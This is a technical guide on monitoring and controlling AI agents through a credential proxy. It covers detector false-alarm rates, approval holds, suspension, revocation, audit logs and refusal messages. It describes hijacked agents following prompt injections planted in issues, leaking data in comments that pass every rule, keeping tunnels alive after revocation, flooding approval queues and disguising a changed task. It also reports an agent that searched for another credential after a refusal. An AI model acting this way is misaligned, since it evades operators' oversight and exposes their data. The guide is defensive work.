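A newer detector, *Skynet*, comes much closer to the false-positive rate that a large operator needs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained it on 4,494 harmless sessions and set its threshold to flag fewer than 1% of them. It flagged 5 of 562 other harmless sessions, or 0.89%. It caught every abnormal session in two benchmarks and 82.7% of those in ATBench. In the same test, TraceAegis caught only 34.6% of the abnormal ATBench sessions and flagged 3.38% of the harmless ones. Skynet can also rescore a session after each step, so an operator could act before the session ends.

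But the harmless sessions came from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, while the abnormal ones came from different collections, so Skynet may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Several older detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison also scored almost perfectly on the two easier benchmarks, which adds to that suspicion. When Zavrak compared ATBench's attacks with its own harmless sessions, XGBoost did far worse, though the difference in method may explain some of the gap.

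Five false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, which could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2%. Skynet's records include the agent's plans and its messages to other agents, which may never pass through a proxy.

### When attacks are rare

A detector that flags 7.1% of harmless sessions may seem fairly accurate, but harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are attacks. With Zavrak's figures for XGBoost:

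```
true alarms  = 10 × 0.927    ≈ 9
false alarms = 9,990 × 0.071 ≈ 709
share of alarms that are real = 9.27 / (9.27 + 709.29) ≈ 1.3%
```

If each alarm takes five minutes to examine, the 718 alarms take about 60 hours of work a day. Improving recall would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all ten attacks would raise the share of real alarms only to 1.4%. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, as the table shows for the same 10,000 sessions and recall.

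| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 709 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.5% |
| 0.09% | 9 | About half |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, the detector must flag no more than about one in 1,100 harmless sessions. Skynet's reported false-alarm rate is almost ten times higher.

Axelsson made this argument about conventional computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In his example, a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

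Axelsson then considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. He concluded that false alarms limit such a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

He also expected staff to learn to ignore all alarms if only a low share were real, even when there were few enough to investigate. His evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. If that holds for people who monitor agents, even the 0.09% target is too lenient.

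Even confirming that a detector meets that target is hard. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is no higher than 0.09%, an operator would have to test about 3,300 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. RAS-Eval contains only 605 harmless sessions. A detector that judges each request separately needs an even lower false alarm rate per request. If it wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in 5.8% of harmless 60-request sessions.

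Published evaluations seldom show this. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sessions, and that no evaluation varied the share. They calculated that one of their detectors, which had an AUROC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks. That share is 20 times the one in the example above.

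If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real, compared with 3.9% if they were all hard cases from the benchmark. An operator whose agents do unusual but legitimate work should expect a figure nearer 3.9%.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, so judging actions against the task seems to carry over to new settings better than learned patterns. With an open model, Llama 3.3, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of real alarms rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5% on AgentDrift. The proxy would also need a trustworthy copy of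 the user's request to use such a monitor.

False alarms create less work for a small operator. The issue-sorting agent runs one session a night, so a false-positive rate of 7.1% means about one false alarm every two weeks, and the maintainer can easily read through the comments from that session. But if attacks are rare, most of the alarms would still be false, and the maintainer might stop checking after a few months.

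### What a log can show afterwards

Anthropic warns that data theft by a hijacked agent appears in the log only as a successful, authorised call. This is accurate for a log with only methods, paths and status codes, and Zavrak's metadata results largely support it, but it is too strong for a log that also contains arguments and responses. Zavrak's detectors analysed only finished sessions, and the best found 92.7% of the attacks on RAS-Eval.

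Those results don't show that a later search would find the kind of theft Anthropic has in mind. GraphSAGE missed most of the attacks that changed only the arguments, and a theft through an approved service may differ from normal work in just one argument. A later search also can't recover data that has already left. These are good reasons to inspect tool responses before the model reads them, as Anthropic prefers, and it says a small, fast model can do this. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code's auto mode, a check before each action catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, but its account doesn't include the false alarm rate.

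The proxy already reads incoming issues and outgoing comments, so the maintainer can scan the issues before the agent reads them and keep a record of the comments. The scan may prevent an attack, and the record lets the maintainer look for one that the scan missed. Whichever way an operator inspects the traffic, a detector of unusual behaviour will miss misuse that stays within the normal range.

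## What happens after a refusal or an alarm

When a detector flags the issue-sorting agent, the response can range from logging the event to cutting the agent off. Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, so the operator needs responses that do little harm when the alarm is false.

### Six responses

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Misuse that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | A few minutes of reading | Weak signs of any kind, such as a busy hour |
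| Slow the agent down | Work finishes late | Many calls that are harmless one at a time |
| Refuse one request | One step of the task fails | A call the job never needs, or one to the wrong recipient |
| Hold the request for a person | The agent waits and somebody is interrupted | An irreversible call that the job occasionally needs |
| Suspend the session | The whole task stops | Signs that someone has hijacked the agent |
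| Revoke access | Every task stops until somebody authorises the agent again | A compromised agent or a stolen device |

The proxy can take the first two steps automatically on weak evidence, because the agent can keep working. If 18 comments in an hour raise an alarm, the proxy could cut the comment limiter's refill from 20 an hour to 4. If the alarm was false and the night was just busy, some reporters would get their questions late. A slower refill doesn't stop a single destructive request, so the proxy has to refuse or hold that request before it reaches GitHub.

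Suspension is for cases where one request casts doubt on the rest. Suppose the agent reads issue 1347 and then tries to create a webhook. The rules block the webhook, so the attempt does no harm, but it suggests that the agent is following instructions in the issue. Its next comment might contain private text and still satisfy every rule, but suspending the session would block it.

### Holding a request for approval

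OneCLI is an open-source gateway that adds credentials to agents' requests, and its operators can mark a rule as requiring a person's approval. Suppose the maintainer adds a rule that lets the issue-sorting agent delete spam comments, but only with approval. Each deletion then goes through these steps:

1. The gateway matches the DELETE request to the rule before it adds the credential.
2. It keeps the agent's connection open and reads the first 4 KB of the body as a preview, according to mutasem101, in *Don’t Give Your AI Agent API Keys. Give It a Gateway*.
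3. The reviewer receives the method, the full address, the headers without credentials, the preview, the agent's name and the time when the request expires. OneCLI's *List pending approvals* sets out these fields.
4. If the reviewer approves, the gateway forwards the request. If the reviewer denies it, the agent gets a 403 response.
5. If nobody decides within five minutes, the gateway refuses the request. OneCLI's *Submit an approval decision* specifies an error for a reviewer who answers after that.

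The preview may not contain what the reviewer needs. A request to delete a comment has no body, and its path identifies the comment only by number, so the maintainer has to open the comment on GitHub to see whether it is spam. The preview also cuts off bodies longer than 4 KB. A comment of 2,000 English characters fits, but 2,000 Chinese characters take about 6,000 bytes, so the last third is hidden. A GitHub issue of 65,000 characters would be almost entirely hidden, and an attacker could put private text after a harmless opening. An operator can prevent this by refusing any request that needs approval and has a body longer than the preview.

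Approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. OneCLI holds the original request, so the agent can't alter it during the wait. The gateway in Docker's *MCP access policies* checks a confirmed request again before forwarding it and refuses it if it has changed. NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which approval opens the endpoint for the rest of the session, so later requests to it need no approval, including any that an attacker prompts the agent to make.

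Even an unchanged request can become wrong while it waits, for example if the commenter replaces the spam with a real bug report. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore advise rechecking the facts behind an approval just before acting on it, and making each approval expire and work only once.

The five-minute limit doesn't suit an agent that works overnight, because the gateway will refuse every deletion while the maintainer is asleep. Permit's gateway for MCP tools has the same default. According to *Require human approval for agent tool calls*, its reviewers can extend the wait to as much as an hour, but only if they are watching in the last minute. Unless the operator has set up email or Slack notifications, only people looking at the dashboard learn that a request is waiting. For the issue-sorting agent, it would be better to collect proposed deletions in a list that the maintainer reviews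 in the morning.

### Which calls to hold

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. If the proxy held every comment from the issue-sorting agent for approval, the maintainer would get 17 requests in the busiest hour, or about one every three and a half minutes. After a few nights of approving sensible questions about version numbers, the maintainer would probably approve a comment containing private text just as quickly.

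Fixed boundaries can remove most of these decisions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed changes inside the project folder and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic has also handed many of the remaining decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It misses some actions that overstep the task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but he worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage.

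A person's attention is best kept for calls that the job sometimes needs, that are hard to undo, and that occur rarely enough for someone to examine each one. Applied to the issue-sorting agent, this gives:

| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a label | Forward | Easy to undo |
| Post a comment | Forward, within the limit | Too frequent to review |
| Delete a spam comment | Hold | Rare and permanent |
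| Delete the repository | Refuse | The job never needs it |

The operator should also limit how many requests can be held at once. Permit's gateway holds up to 50 by default and refuses any more. A hijacked agent could fill the queue with pointless requests, which would block other agents' legitimate ones and tempt the reviewer to use the "Approve All" button.

Holding a request also requires a proxy that can read it. Permit's web proxy can pause a request when a separate check flags it as possibly outside the agent's task, but according to *HTTP Egress Proxy*, this works only for unencrypted HTTP and intercepted HTTPS.

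### Suspending an agent whose task has changed

Permit's optional identity check, which makes an agent declare its task in twelve words, can suspend the agent automatically. Suppose the issue-sorting agent first declares that it reads and labels bug reports. After reading a malicious issue, it registers again with "list every project member, gather their addresses, send all to compliance endpoint". The gateway compares the two declarations, blocks the session, and then denies the agent's requests and any further attempts to register.

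*Security* describes a block response that contains a link, which the agent shows to the person running it. That person signs in, sees what the agent last declared, and either approves the agent again or keeps it blocked. Only the account that authorised the agent can lift the block this way, and anyone else who opens the link gets an error. An operator can also clear the block with a command, which is the only way to unblock an automated agent that no person has authorised. The log records who cleared the block.

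It makes sense to send the decision to the person who authorised the agent, because that person knows what the task was. A central security team might not know whether "gather their addresses" was part of the job. But the review screen shows the agent's own description, and a hijacked agent can describe its new task in harmless terms. A wrong approval also has a lasting effect, because the agent's next declaration starts a new baseline. If that declaration describes the attacker's task, the gateway will treat that task as normal.

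A false alarm can waste a whole night's work, because an agent that describes the same job in different words could stay blocked until the maintainer wakes up. The operator should test how often ordinary declarations trigger a block before using this check on an unattended agent.

### Revoking access

In Permit's system, a person can use a web page to withdraw an agent's permission, and the proxy's new authorisation checks for that agent then fail. *Authorization & Trust* explains that the agent's existing proxy access token, the short-lived pass that identifies it to the proxy, keeps working until it expires unless the person also ticks an option to deny existing tokens. Anyone revoking access because of an attack should tick that option.

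Even then, an open passthrough connection may continue. The proxy authorises such a connection once, when the agent asks for a tunnel to a host. After that it copies encrypted bytes and can't detect where one request ends and the next begins, so it can't check the agent's permission again. A hijacked agent could keep the tunnel from timing out by sending a little data now and then. It couldn't use the maintainer's GitHub credential through the tunnel, but it could keep uploading files if the server at the other end accepts them.

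With TLS interception, the proxy checks for revocation at each request, so the first request after a revocation fails. Other changes can take longer. Permit's proxy applies a changed rule only to new connections, even when it intercepts them. mutasem101 reports that OneCLI caches credentials and policies for 60 seconds, so a change may take up to a minute to take effect.

In an emergency, the operator can cut the sandbox's network connection at the firewall, which ends every tunnel and preserves the sandbox's files for an investigation. If the GitHub credential itself has leaked, the maintainer has to revoke it at GitHub, which stops every agent that shares it. Claude Cowork avoids this by giving each session its own credential, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credential.

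### The loss before a person acts

An alarm that needs a person's response doesn't stop an agent until that person acts. Suppose a stranger hijacks the issue-sorting agent and the maintainer stops it 30 minutes later. The comment limiter starts with at most 10 credits and gains 20 an hour, so the agent can post at most 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 comments. GitHub's own limits of 80 a minute and 500 an hour would allow 500 in the same 30 minutes.

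| Time until somebody stops the agent | Most comments with the limiter | Most comments under GitHub's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 80 |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 400 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 500 |
| 8 hours | 170 | 4,000 |

Under GitHub's limits alone, the agent could post all 500 comments in just over six minutes, so a maintainer who arrived after half an hour would be too late to stop any of them. With the comment limiter, 500 comments would take at least 24.5 hours, which leaves time for somebody to notice even a weak signal. The read limiter similarly reduces how much the agent can fetch before somebody responds. In 30 minutes it allows 210 requests, or 6,300 issues at 30 a page, while GitHub would allow 500,000 issues.

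The 30 minutes start with the first harmful comment, so they include detection time. If the detector checks its counts only once an hour, it could add up to an hour to the delay and raise the limit on the loss to 40 comments. The operator can shorten the delay by letting the proxy act before the maintainer does. If the detector recognises an unusual sequence after four comments in a row, the proxy could block all further comments until the maintainer has looked. The loss would then be four comments even if the maintainer slept until morning, and a false alarm would only make some reporters wait.

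### What the log must contain

Once the agent has stopped, the maintainer needs to find out what it did, what it had read beforehand, and who had authorised it. The log can answer these questions if each record contains:

- the time, the session, the agent and the person it was acting for
- the method, the path, and the text of anything the agent sent
- the rule that matched and the proxy's decision
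- GitHub's status code and the number of the comment it created
- the reviewer's decision, if the request needed approval.

The maintainer can use the comment numbers to delete exactly the comments the agent posted, even though GitHub shows them under the maintainer's own name. The sequence of reads before the first bad comment may show which issue was malicious. According to OneCLI's *Gateway Errors*, the refusal the agent receives includes an approval ID that can be used to find the decision in the audit log.

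Many logs record only part of each request. According to its documentation, fnox, another proxy that adds credentials, records the method, domain, path and the name of the secret it used, but never headers or bodies. This protects private data, but the log could show an investigator that the agent had commented on issue 1347 without showing what it wrote. If somebody has since deleted the comment, the text may be gone.

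Permit describes two further gaps in its proxy's log. The first is that the proxy sometimes drops records, so a request may have been made even if the log has no record of it. Numbering the records in each session would at least make missing records detectable. For write requests, the proxy could also save the record before forwarding the request, and refuse the request if the save fails. This adds a short delay, which is acceptable at 20 comments an hour.

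The second gap is that a record names the agent but not the person who authorised it. An investigator has to match the agent's ID against the list of people who gave it permission. If two maintainers have authorised the same agent, that list may not show whose task led to a particular comment. Permit's gateway for MCP tools logs the person with each decision, according to *How Permit MCP Gateway works with Permit.io*. The same page says logs are kept for seven days on the free plan, so an operator who discovers an attack later than that would need a separate copy.

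### Wording a refusal

A program often retries after an error, and an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. When the agent at PocketOS hit a credential problem, it searched for a different credential. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one company's team found a refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, so agents meet refusals often enough for the wording of a refusal to matter.

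The worst way to refuse a request is to let it fail without explanation. In the NVIDIA set-up where approval opens an endpoint for the session, the agent receives a network error when the operator denies its request. It can't tell this from a broken connection, which would be worth retrying. OneCLI returns a specific error code and an explanation, and adds the header `x-should-retry: false` to every final refusal. If the gateway restarts while a request is waiting for approval, it returns status 503 and tells the agent to retry, because the request hasn't been refused.

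For an attempt to close issue 1347, the example's proxy could return:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Content-Type: application/json
x-should-retry: false

{
  "error": "blocked_by_policy",
  "message": "This task does not permit closing issues. Do not retry
   or try another route. Leave issue 1347 open, mention it in your
   final report, and continue with the next issue."
}
```

The refusal message identifies the forbidden action, rules out a retry and gives the agent something useful to do next. If the agent can't finish without the request, the message should tell it to stop and ask the maintainer.

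When a request for approval times out, Permit's message says that nobody responded and suggests contacting an administrator or retrying later. An agent that retried immediately after each timeout could send a sleeping maintainer the same request 96 times in eight hours. OneCLI prevents this by treating a timeout as a final denial, but its sample message doesn't tell the agent whether a person made a decision. A better message would say that nobody reviewed the request and that the agent should leave it for the morning.

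Some refusals prompt the agent to ask for more access. When an agent lacks permission to use a stored Gmail credential, OneCLI returns a link and an instruction to ask the user to attach the account. This helps when the operator forgot a setup step. But if an issue filed by a stranger prompted the request, the agent will pass the stranger's demand to the maintainer as if the task required it. The proxy should offer such links only for services that the operator expects the agent to use.

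The agent can ignore any of these messages, so the proxy should also count refusals. Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the developer after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. The issue-sorting agent is allowed only a few kinds of request and should rarely be refused, so its proxy could suspend the session after three refusals of any kind.
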